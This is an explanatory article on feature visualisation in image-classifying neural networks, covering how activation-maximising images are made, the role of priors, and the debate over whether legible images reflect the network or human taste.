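# Feature visualisation images: scientific understanding of a neural network or human aesthetic preference?

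## How a feature visualisation is made

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly ones that process images. A computer synthesises a picture that one chosen part of the network responds to strongly, and researchers take the picture as evidence of what that part detects. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), applying it to networks that modelled handwritten digits and small patches of photographs.

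Feature visualisation resembles earlier experiments in neuroscience. In the 1950s the neurophysiologists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the modern technique as the same search for a preferred stimulus, except that a program now builds the stimulus from scratch.

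An unconstrained search produces pictures that look like noise. Researchers get recognisable pictures only after they add constraints, and they disagree about how much of the result then comes from the network.

### The classifier and its units

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel if it is in colour, and passes through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small grids called filters, and each filter slides across the whole picture and applies the same weights at every position. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a large collection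 of images and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the network they visualised in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The network has five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers, the last of which has one output per category. On photographs not used in training, the correct category was missing from its five highest-scoring categories 17.7% of the time.

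A unit is whatever part of the network a researcher chooses to study. It may be one neuron at one position, a whole channel (the output of one filter at all positions), a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mixture of neurons), or one of the category scores at the end of the network. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

A first-layer unit can be visualised without a search, by plotting its weights. The unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and among all inputs of a given overall size, the one that gives the largest sum is proportional to the weights. Deeper units depend on the pixels through many nonlinear steps, so a plot of their weights has no direct meaning as a picture. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method for visualising these deeper units.

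### The search

The program begins with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and records the unit's activation. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose a little. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and it repeats the cycle on the new image, often for thousands of steps. In symbols:

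x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + ε · ∂a(x<sub>t</sub>)/∂x<sub>t</sub>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the image after t steps, a is the unit's activation and ε is the step size. Simonyan and colleagues point out that training uses the same backward calculation to change the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead.

Erhan and colleagues, who introduced the method, started from images filled with random values between 0 and 1. After each step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset, because otherwise the search could raise the activation just by making pixels more extreme. They stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise. They ran nine random starts for a unit, and most ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a deep unit's activation can in principle have many separate peaks. They also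 fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited only the unit it was made for. However, when they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to 20 × 20, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, which cast some doubt on whether one image could characterise a unit. They suspected that their earlier success had depended on simple data.

To visualise a category output, a program can maximise either the category's raw score or its probability. Classifiers usually compute the probabilities with a softmax, a function that converts the raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. A program can therefore raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of the other categories, without making the image any more dog-like. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score for this reason. However, an image made this way may not show what distinguishes the chosen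 unit from others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image synthesised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

### The penalty

Nearly every version of the method adds a second term to the quantity that the program maximises:

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [a(x) − λR(x)]

The symbol argmax<sub>x</sub> stands for the image x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible, and x* is that image or, in practice, the best one the search finds. As before, a(x) is the activation. R(x) is a penalty, a number that is large for the kinds of image researchers want to avoid. The factor λ is zero or positive and sets how heavily the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R, which discourages extreme colours. Another common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between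 neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still states the formula in the same form.

To illustrate what λ does with invented numbers, suppose the search has only two candidates. A noise image gives the unit an activation of 12 and has a penalty of 20, while a dog-like image gives an activation of 8 and has a penalty of 3.

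| λ | Noise image | Dog-like image | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | Noise |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 7.7 | Noise |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | Dog-like |

The two images score equally when 12 − 20λ = 8 − 3λ, which gives λ = 4/17, or about 0.24. The network and both images are the same in every row. A researcher would publish the dog with λ set at 0.5 but the noise with λ set at 0.1, and critics argue that human taste enters through this choice.

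The penalty can also be interpreted in terms of probability, which is why researchers call it a prior. Nguyen and colleagues treat the search as a compromise between images that excite the unit and images that are likely in the first place. A penalty on squared pixel values then corresponds to assuming that images follow a bell curve around the average image. Dropping the penalty means assuming instead that all arrangements of pixels are equally likely. Hardly any of those arrangements look like photographs, so a search without the penalty is unlikely to end at one.

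### What an unconstrained search finds

When λ is zero, the image usually fills with high-frequency patterns, a fine pixel-scale texture that activates the unit strongly but looks like noise to people. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of a standard classifier, which labels it a bell pepper although no person would. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports mostly unrecognisable images, made in this way, that a network assigns to a category with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise but lowered the confidence slightly, the same trade-off as in the invented example.

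In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described a recipe that researchers still use. They found that carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise. They judged that a long enough search also brought out some of what the unit detects, but the noise dominated the picture. They said they did not fully understand why the patterns form, but suspected the operations that shrink the picture as it passes through the network.

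Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, meaning that they apply their filters only at every second position. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example, in which a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time over a 16 × 16 image of ones. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at the lower right pixel of each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three. A program that follows this gradient adds a regular grid to the image. With a 3 × 3 filter and the same stride, the filter's positions overlap unevenly, and Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) calculate in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that some pixels take part in four times as many sums as others. Several such layers in a row can compound the effect.

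Max pooling, which shrinks a picture by keeping only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same pattern. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the jumps. With the fine detail filtered out, the gradient still predicted the effect of small changes to the input almost as well as the full gradient. The researchers were studying heat maps that explain single decisions, not synthesising images, but the gradient is the same kind of quantity in both cases. The result from the untrained network is good evidence that some of the noise comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned.

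Probably not all of it does. High-frequency patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or built so that a network responds strongly or wrongly for reasons people cannot see. If the same search starts from a photograph of a school bus, a change too small for people to notice can make the network classify it as an ostrich. Olah and colleagues even say that optimisation without constraints ends in adversarial examples. What the patterns mean then depends on what adversarial examples are, and researchers disagree about that. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to patterns that do predict the category in the training data, although people cannot make sense of them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes such cases but separates them from "adversarial bugs", irregular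 blind spots of one particular trained network that correspond to nothing in the data.

Cleaning up the picture by removing an architectural artefact or a blind spot loses little information about the unit, because neither has much to do with how the unit treats ordinary photographs. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right about a given pattern, removing it makes the picture more legible (a person recognises something in it more readily) and less faithful (it shows less of what the unit responds to on its ordinary inputs). Nobody can tell by eye which kind of pattern a given patch of noise is.

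### Three families of prior

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. One family, frequency penalties, targets the noise directly. The program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at each step. Both methods also suppress real edges, because edges are fine-scale detail too. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, reduces this problem a little.

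Transformation robustness demands that the image go on exciting the unit after small random movements. At every step the 2017 recipe does the following, in this order:

- pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the border;
- shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels (the "jitter");
- scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
- rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
- shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels;
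- crops the padding away.

The program takes 2,560 such steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. A pixel-scale grid affects the network only when it lines up with the grid on which the network samples the image. When the image shifts at random between steps, the gradients from successive steps put the grid in different places and partly cancel, as Odena and colleagues observed in DeepDream, a Google program that excites a whole layer at once. An ear or an eye still has its effect after a shift of a few pixels.

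Learned priors use a model of what real images look like. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a second network, the generator, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They first train the generator to produce realistic images, and the search then adjusts the 4,096 numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures have natural colours and whole objects. However, a viewer can no longer be sure whether a given detail comes from the unit or from the generator, as both they and Olah and colleagues acknowledge. Nguyen and colleagues partly defend the method by reporting that their generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it did not force every result to look like a photograph.

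Olah and colleagues place the families on a spectrum that runs from no constraint at all to a plain search through a dataset.

| Position | What limits the image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | Nothing | High-frequency patterns dominate |
| Frequency penalty | A cost on fine-scale variation | Real edges incur the cost too |
| Transformation robustness | Small movements must not destroy the effect | Parts of an object may repeat without an overall structure |
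| Learned prior | The generator's range | Details may come from the generator |
| Dataset search | Only existing images qualify | Things that merely accompany the cause appear as well |

One part of the 2017 recipe, the way it stores the image, has no clear place on the spectrum. The program stores the image as a sum of waves instead of pixels, rescaled so that fine and coarse waves carry equal energy, with the usual correlations between colours removed. This doesn't change which image is best under the formula, but the search takes a different route and may stop at a different peak. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. It reports that, with every other prior switched off, storing the image this way seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, so in effect the method favours some images over others even though it adds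 no penalty to the formula.

Current work still draws on these methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that plain optimisation often gives high-frequency artefacts and returned to the 2017 transformations. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values, and applies them to the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a layer's activations into many rarely active directions, which researchers then study as units. Newer priors rely more on the statistics of natural images. MACO, the method used in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations*, keeps the strength of each wave in the image constant and changes only how the waves line up. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the unit's activation to steer a diffusion model,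 which generates images by turning noise into a picture in small steps.

A published image always depends on the settings used to make it as well as on the unit it depicts. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks that classify tissue samples, lists the architecture, the layer and the optimisation settings among the things that shape the image, and advises against reading the images as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

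### Natural exemplars and the claim about causes

Natural exemplars, at the far end of the spectrum, are real images from a dataset that strongly activate a unit. To find them, a researcher runs the dataset through the network and keeps the images with the highest activations, often the top nine. Erhan and colleagues described difficulties with this method in 2009. They did not know how many images to keep or how to establish what the images had in common. Often only part of an image causes the activation, and it is hard to determine which part by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

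Olah and colleagues made this the main argument for synthesis, writing that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Birds and branches appear together in photographs, but a synthesised image starts from noise, so a branch appears only if it raises the activation.

That reasoning is sound for a search with a weak prior, if "cause" means only that a pattern produces activation. High-frequency patterns do this too, although they may play no part when the network processes a photograph. The argument is weaker with a learned prior. A generator trained on photographs has learned that branches accompany birds, so it may add a branch that contributes nothing to the activation. The 2017 article itself associates strong priors with a risk of "misleading correlations". It supports its reasoning with side-by-side pictures for selected units,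 which illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it holds.

The same article also describes the advantages of natural exemplars. They show a unit's response at medium and low activations as well as at the peak, and they show variety, whereas plain optimisation tends to return one extreme image. To get variety from synthesis, the researchers produced several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the single optimised image has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set includes images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to fur texture. The natural exemplars broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another GoogLeNet unit responded to cats,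 foxes and cars. No single picture could represent such a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things.

### What it means to understand a unit

People who argue about whether these images give understanding do not always mean the same thing by "understanding". In the most modest sense, understanding a unit means being able to predict which new images will activate it. This is easy to test. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) presents a description of a unit with two images and asks which image activates the unit more.

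In a more demanding sense, understanding a unit means knowing which parts of an image cause it to activate. Images that strongly activate the unit may not be enough to determine this, so *From Activation to Intervention* also uses interventions to describe units. For each example, the method reconstructs the image with the unit's activation turned down and then turned up, and looks for the visual property that changes consistently.

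Understanding can also mean the practical ability to find a behaviour in the network or change it. *SALVE*, for example, uses synthesised images to identify what a direction represents, as part of a method for controlling what the network does by editing such directions.

A person can have one kind of understanding of a unit without the others. Someone who saw only the first picture of unit 143 and concluded that the unit detects dogs' heads would correctly predict its response to most photographs of dogs. But they would be wrong about the cause, which is mainly the fur, and could not explain the spoon. An engineer who switched the unit off to stop the network from recognising dogs' heads might find that the network still recognised them by their eyes and outlines, and had become worse at distinguishing furry textures.

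## The argument that legible images reflect human taste

Defenders and critics of feature visualisation agree that an unconstrained search usually produces noise and that researchers choose the constraints that prevent this. The critics infer that the pictures show what people find meaningful at least as much as what the network computes. These critics come from art and media studies, philosophy and machine learning, and their arguments vary.

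### Pre-interpretation and metapictures

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, examines the everyday idea that people can understand a model by looking at a picture of it. He argues that such a picture always depends on earlier technical decisions, which he calls pre-interpretation. One is how to reduce the network's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, to the two or three dimensions that people can picture. The other is which prior, or assumption about what images look like, to use when searching for an image. Both decisions put the network's states into human terms before a viewer interprets the picture.

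Offert also doubts that a network's internal states can be translated accurately into human terms. He calls them "non-concepts", meaning that nothing in ordinary experience corresponds to them and that people can describe them only by what they are not. He illustrates this with language models that represent each word as a point in space. To complete an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes a new point, which may lie between the words in the vocabulary. The program then lists the nearest words, but none of them is exactly the answer.

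Offert does use the word "aesthetic", but for a bias that enters through the training data rather than the prior. The case concerns open_nsfw, a network released by Yahoo that scores how unsuitable a picture is for a workplace. Gabriel Goh used the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues to synthesise pictures across the range of scores. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, and Goh thought that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. The category "not pornographic" is defined only by what it excludes, so someone had to choose what would represent it, and Offert argues that such choices build a human, aesthetic bias into a model. The case arguably supports feature visualisation, since the pictures gave a clue to the contents of training data that Yahoo had not released. However, the generator had learned from photographs and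 may have contributed some of the scenery.

In later work with a co-author, Offert claimed more strongly that an image's capacity to represent the network is inversely proportional to its legibility. On this view, the unconstrained image may be the closest possible picture of what a unit has learned, although a person sees nothing in it. Every constraint makes the image easier to read but less faithful to the network. Frequency penalties add visible structure. Learned priors also add separate, whole objects, whereas the network spreads an object's properties over many units and reuses those units for other objects.

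Offert and his co-author call the images "technical metapictures". They take the term "metapicture" from the picture theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who uses it for pictures about pictures, such as a drawing of a man drawing. A technical metapicture is a picture about how a machine sees. A photograph is a trace of the light that reached the camera, but a feature visualisation is closer to a textbook illustration, where someone has decided how to show something invisible. The two critics don't want researchers to give the images up, and they used some themselves to look for oddities in ImageNet. Offert had already recommended the images to art historians who accept their "peculiar representational status" in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art* (2018).

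The claim of inverse proportion is too strong. Nobody has measured the two quantities it relates, and there are clear exceptions. For example, a plot of a first-layer unit's weights often looks like an edge at some angle, which is easy to read, and it also shows exactly what the unit responds to most. The claim is more plausible for deep units, whose pictures depend on a search.

### The researchers' own loop

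Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, a post for the reading group of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, focuses on the people who design the method. He distinguishes two loops. In the inner loop, a program follows an explicit formula, repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a unit's activation. In the outer loop, researchers adjust the program by trying a different penalty or a new set of random movements. They have no explicit formula for judging the results, and keep a change if the pictures make more sense to them. Crook adds that he is not accusing anyone of deception.

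The technical literature supports his description. According to *Feature Visualization*, notable papers on the subject usually present a way of constraining the image as one of their main points. Olah and colleagues recommend maximising a category's raw score partly because, in their experience, this gives images of "better visual quality". They also store the image as waves, and say that a fair comparison is difficult but the results "seem a lot better". Nguyen and colleagues compare the output of seven methods and judge that their own generator gives the most natural colours and the most realistic overall structure, though they acknowledge that "it is a subjective judgement". They also call for rigorous ways to evaluate the methods, which suggests that in 2019 the field had none that satisfied them.

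### Four claims about taste

The claim that the pictures reflect human taste can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Part of a legible image's content can come from the prior. How much depends on the prior. A blur contains no information about dogs, so if an ear appears in an image that the program blurs at every step, the ear's shape must have come from the network's gradient. A generator trained on photographs, by contrast, can add a whole dog around the ear. Zhou and colleagues write that even hand-designed constraints "may introduce external biases". But if the same settings produce fur for one unit and car wheels for another, the units must differ in some way, even if a learned prior has exaggerated the difference.

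Crook's main claim is a separate one, that researchers keep the methods whose output they like. The remarks about visual quality show that they do, but this does not make the output wrong. People focusing a microscope also turn the knob until the picture looks right, and biologists trust the result because independent checks have shown that sharp images are usually accurate. Feature visualisation needs similar checks before legibility can count as a sign of accuracy.

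Researchers may also publish only the best-looking pictures. The record of *Feature Visualization* is mixed on this point. Its appendix shows every channel of GoogLeNet, but a caption says that one set of images, made for random directions in a layer's activations, was "hand-picked for interpretability". Offert and his co-author likewise selected by hand the images that they discuss. Selection can also happen among several runs for one target. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. For a region of the cortex known to respond to faces, the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face, and the paper recommends choosing representative images "by inspection" instead of by activation. The advice is reasonable for an illustration, because the results were face-like across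 runs. However, a reader who sees only the chosen picture will overestimate how clearly the faces usually emerge. (Researchers have since tested whether people do any better with hand-picked units than with random ones.)

The last claim is that readers may infer from an intelligible image that the network itself is intelligible. Crook warns against this inference. It would be unsafe even if every image were faithful, because a clear picture of one unit doesn't show how the network combines thousands of them. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons did. An interpretable picture is therefore only weak evidence that a unit is one of the natural parts of the network's computation.

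Different evidence would count against each claim:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The prior supplies the content | The same content appears under very different priors |
| Researchers keep the methods whose output they like | They choose methods by a measured standard fixed in advance |
| Researchers publish the best-looking pictures | They show every unit and every run, or a random sample |
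| Readers infer too much from a clear picture | People who see the pictures predict the network's behaviour correctly |

### Beauty, legibility and naturalness

"Taste" covers three properties of an image. An image is beautiful if people enjoy looking at it, legible if they easily recognise something in it, and natural if it has the colours, textures and overall structure of a photograph. For example, a pictogram on a toilet door is legible, but it is neither natural nor especially beautiful. A close-up photograph of gravel is natural, but many people would not recognise it.

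The critics' main arguments are about legibility, not beauty. Offert wrote in 2017 about legibility and about naturalness as the means by which researchers achieve it, and his remark about aesthetic bias applies to the Yahoo network's training data. His later claim of inverse proportion is also about legibility, and Crook uses "intelligibility" to mean the same thing. The critics have therefore given good reasons to think that researchers prefer pictures they can read, which is a narrower conclusion than that they prefer pictures they find attractive.

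Legibility also depends on the viewer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) is a philosophical discussion of patterns that networks use and people do not. It suggests that people may miss some of these patterns only because human vision is not sharp enough, and raises the question of whether people would classify things by such patterns if they could recognise them.

DeepDream, the Google program that excites a whole layer at once, shows that an image can attract people without revealing much about any unit. The program usually starts from a photograph and raises the sum of the layer's squared activations. Squaring makes the gradient give the most weight to units that already respond strongly, so a patch of cloud that slightly excites a dog unit can grow into a dog. After Google published the code in 2015, artists used it to make works that galleries exhibited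 and sold. Buyers did not need to know which unit had produced a given eye or snout, and they could not have worked it out from the picture because the program had excited all the units together.

Tom White's sculpture *Atlas of Perception* is a wheel of screens showing animated images of about fifty "concepts" that the artist found inside SigLIP, a Google model trained on images and text. In an interview with the curator Luba Elliott, published in *Reprogramming Sensory Habits* (Elliott, 2025), White explains that he requires every image to be "self-activating", meaning he has checked that the displayed image activates the concept it represents. This rule has nothing to do with attractiveness, and an artist who follows it cannot use an image that has been retouched to look good but no longer excites the unit. White still relies on taste for many choices, including which concepts to show,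 and he says he picks their nicknames "whimsically".

The rule is also weaker than requiring faithfulness. High-frequency noise would easily satisfy it, even if the unit never responded to such noise in photographs. Activation is a minimum requirement, which a scientific paper could meet by printing each image's activation beside it.

### What the noise leaves out

Defenders reply that the noise is misleading too. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, a way to activate units that does not occur in real life, and says that researchers have to get past them to understand how models work in practice. If photographs never contain a certain texture, an image full of that texture shows something that the unit never does in normal use, so removing the texture makes the image more legible and at least as faithful.

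This reply exposes an assumption in the claim of inverse proportion. Offert and his co-author treat the unconstrained image as the standard and measure every other image by its distance from it. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how the unit would respond to any possible input. A security engineer might want to know this, because an attacker can submit any arrangement of pixels. But someone who wants to know how a network recognises dogs in photographs has a different standard, by which the unconstrained image may be the worst of all.

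The probabilistic reading of Nguyen and colleagues makes the same point more precise. The network and the prior together form one model:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here x is an image and y is the chosen unit, for instance the "dog" output. The network supplies p(y | x), the probability of "dog" given the image. The prior supplies p(x), the probability of that image occurring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a noise image a probability of 0.9999 of being a dog and gives a dog-like image 0.9. If all images are equally likely, the product p(y | x)p(x) is higher for the noise image. If the dog-like image is a million times as likely to occur as the noise, its product is about 900,000 times as large, although the network's probabilities are unchanged.

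On this reading, a prior defines which inputs the question is about. It comes from outside the network, as the critics say, but a question about photographs requires some way of specifying photographs. Omitting the prior isn't neutral either, because it changes the question to one about every possible arrangement of pixels.

The probabilistic reading justifies having some prior, but it gives much less support to the particular priors that researchers use. Nobody knows the true p(x) for photographs, and the usual substitutes are crude. A penalty on total variation, for example, treats a blank grey rectangle as the most probable image of all. The weighting is also open to choice, as the rule for updating the image shows:

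x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub> · ∂log p(y | x<sub>t</sub>)/∂x<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> · ∂log p(x<sub>t</sub>)/∂x<sub>t</sub> + random noise

The term with ε<sub>1</sub> moves the image towards something that makes the chosen unit the most active in its layer, and the term with ε<sub>2</sub> moves it towards something realistic. The random noise adds variety. The formula for p(x, y) requires the first two terms to have the same step size, but Nguyen and colleagues then give each its own, which lets a researcher give realism more or less weight. Once the weights differ, the search no longer follows the original product. If someone has set the weights by looking at the pictures, that process is the outer loop that Crook describes. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a prior may suit one network or dataset better than another, which makes it risky to compare networks by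 their pictures.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The defenders' reply also relies on a factual assumption, that the patterns a prior removes play no part when the network processes photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested a closely related question in their work on adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, adjusted so that its average over the data is zero. In a task with two categories, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the category on average:

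E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero

A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the category after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. Ilyas and colleagues focused on features that are useful but not robust. Such a feature predicts the category in ordinary photographs, but a change that people would hardly notice can reverse that relationship.

To test whether these features exist in real data, they built training sets in which only such features could help. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog and the label looks like a mistake. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10,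 a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. Visible features may explain a little of the accuracy in the middle row, because the alterations can slightly strengthen features that match the new label. Goh found that this effect accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The same objection does not apply to the bottom row, where every dog carries the same wrong label, because a network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify real dogs in the test. The network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures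 correctly, so it must have learned something invisible to people that also occurs in real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues apply this result to feature visualisation. They argue that researchers who impose priors on explanations "actually hide features" that are meaningful to the model, and they cite the 2017 Distill article as an example. They conclude that while a network relies on such features, nobody can expect an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They propose discouraging networks from using these features during training, and this proposal is one reason for the later interest in robust networks. Crook cites their work when he says that nobody has conclusively shown that natural images lack the high-frequency patterns.

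The experiment shows that a prior can hide something real, but not how much any particular prior hides. Ilyas and colleagues made very small changes to photographs, whereas feature visualisation usually starts from noise and can change the image without limit. Some of the resulting texture comes from the network's architecture, as Muzellec and colleagues found with their untrained copy. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and the "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* are one example.

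Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the invisible features are. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and gave them to networks that learn in other ways, including a diffusion model, which learns without category labels. In ordinary supervised training on a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave about 65% of the accuracy achieved with the original images. With the diffusion model, they gave only 14%. For robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful for one way of learning and nearly useless for others.

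This is good evidence that the invisible patterns do not capture much about what dogs and cats are. It is weaker support for legible images than it may seem, because feature visualisation is supposed to show what a particular network responds to, including any shortcut it relies on. A picture that leaves out the shortcut may show more about dogs but less about the classifier.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives more support to defenders of legible images. It argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns people can recognise. Fine texture that accompanies a visible coat of fur might be an example. A legible picture of the fur would then omit the texture but still show roughly what the feature responds to. The paper says other non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unconnected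 to anything visible, and a legible picture would miss these altogether.

### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Crook proposes a way to use the images without first settling what the noise means. He borrows psychology's distinction between confirmatory and exploratory studies. In a confirmatory study, researchers specify their analysis before they see the results, because almost any dataset allows many analyses and someone who tries enough of them will probably find a statistically significant effect by chance. In an exploratory study, researchers may try whatever they like, as long as they say so and don't present the outcome as a test of a hypothesis.

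His post for Explainable Intelligent Systems compares such a study with feature visualisation. The network's properties correspond to the data, the method for producing images to the statistical analysis, and the images to the results. The threshold for significance corresponds to the researchers' feeling that an image makes sense. Researchers who adjust the method until they have that feeling cannot then cite the images as proof that the units detect things people understand.

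The comparison is not exact, because a psychologist who keeps changing the analysis of one dataset can produce an effect where none exists, whereas a visualisation method that one team has adjusted on one network can then be kept fixed for all later users. If a later team applies the 2017 recipe unchanged to a new network and shows every unit, the objection is much weaker. In practice teams often do make changes, because different architectures tend to need different settings for the best results, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and "best" again usually means best-looking.

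Crook agrees with the critics that the images alone do not verify a hypothesis about a unit, and that a gallery of clear pictures does not show that a network is intelligible. He also agrees with the defenders that exploration is a necessary first step when nobody yet knows which hypotheses to test, and he thinks its results could help engineers design networks that learn only patterns people can interpret. A hypothesis is just as testable if it came from a picture that someone found appealing.

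Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, similarly encourage researchers who study neural networks in general to begin with intuitions but turn them into clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They argue that relying on intuition has already led to misleading conclusions in some cases, and one of their two main examples is methods that study single neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats the criticism that visualisations of a network's components often serve as "descriptive aids" rather than testable claims.

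A confirmatory test would be simple for unit 143 of GoogLeNet, whose varied images suggested dog fur. Before looking at any activations, a researcher would write down the prediction that the unit responds more to fur without eyes than to dogs' eyes without fur, choose new photographs of each kind, and decide how large a difference would count as confirmation. *Feature Visualization* used a looser check, which was to look through the natural exemplars.

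This kind of test can refute a mistaken reading of a picture, but someone must first think of the right hypothesis to test. Hypotheses that come from legible pictures are about things people can see. If unit 143 also relied on an invisible pattern of the sort Ilyas and colleagues describe, the fur hypothesis might pass the test and still be incomplete. The researcher would notice only if some photographs with equally visible fur produced very different activations.

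## What can be proved about maximally activating images

Critics and defenders of feature visualisation disagree about whether a legible picture shows what a unit responds to most strongly. A separate question is how much a person would learn from the picture if it were perfect, that is, if a program had found the exact input that activates the unit most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that for most kinds of function this input guarantees almost nothing about the unit's response to other inputs. (They also manipulated networks and compared how a network processes synthesised and real images, but the proofs do not depend on those experiments.)

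### Understanding as prediction

The proofs treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation f(x). An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the activation is also a number between 0 and 1. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, d is 150,528. An ideal feature visualisation supplies four things:

Φ(f) = (x<sub>min</sub>, x<sub>max</sub>, f<sub>min</sub>, f<sub>max</sub>)

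Here x<sub>max</sub> is an image that activates the unit most, x<sub>min</sub> is one that activates it least, and f<sub>max</sub> and f<sub>min</sub> are the two activations. Geirhos and colleagues count a person as understanding the unit if these four things let them predict its activation f(x) for new images. The person might predict f(x) exactly or to within a chosen margin, or might only tell whether it is closer to f<sub>max</sub> or to f<sub>min</sub>.

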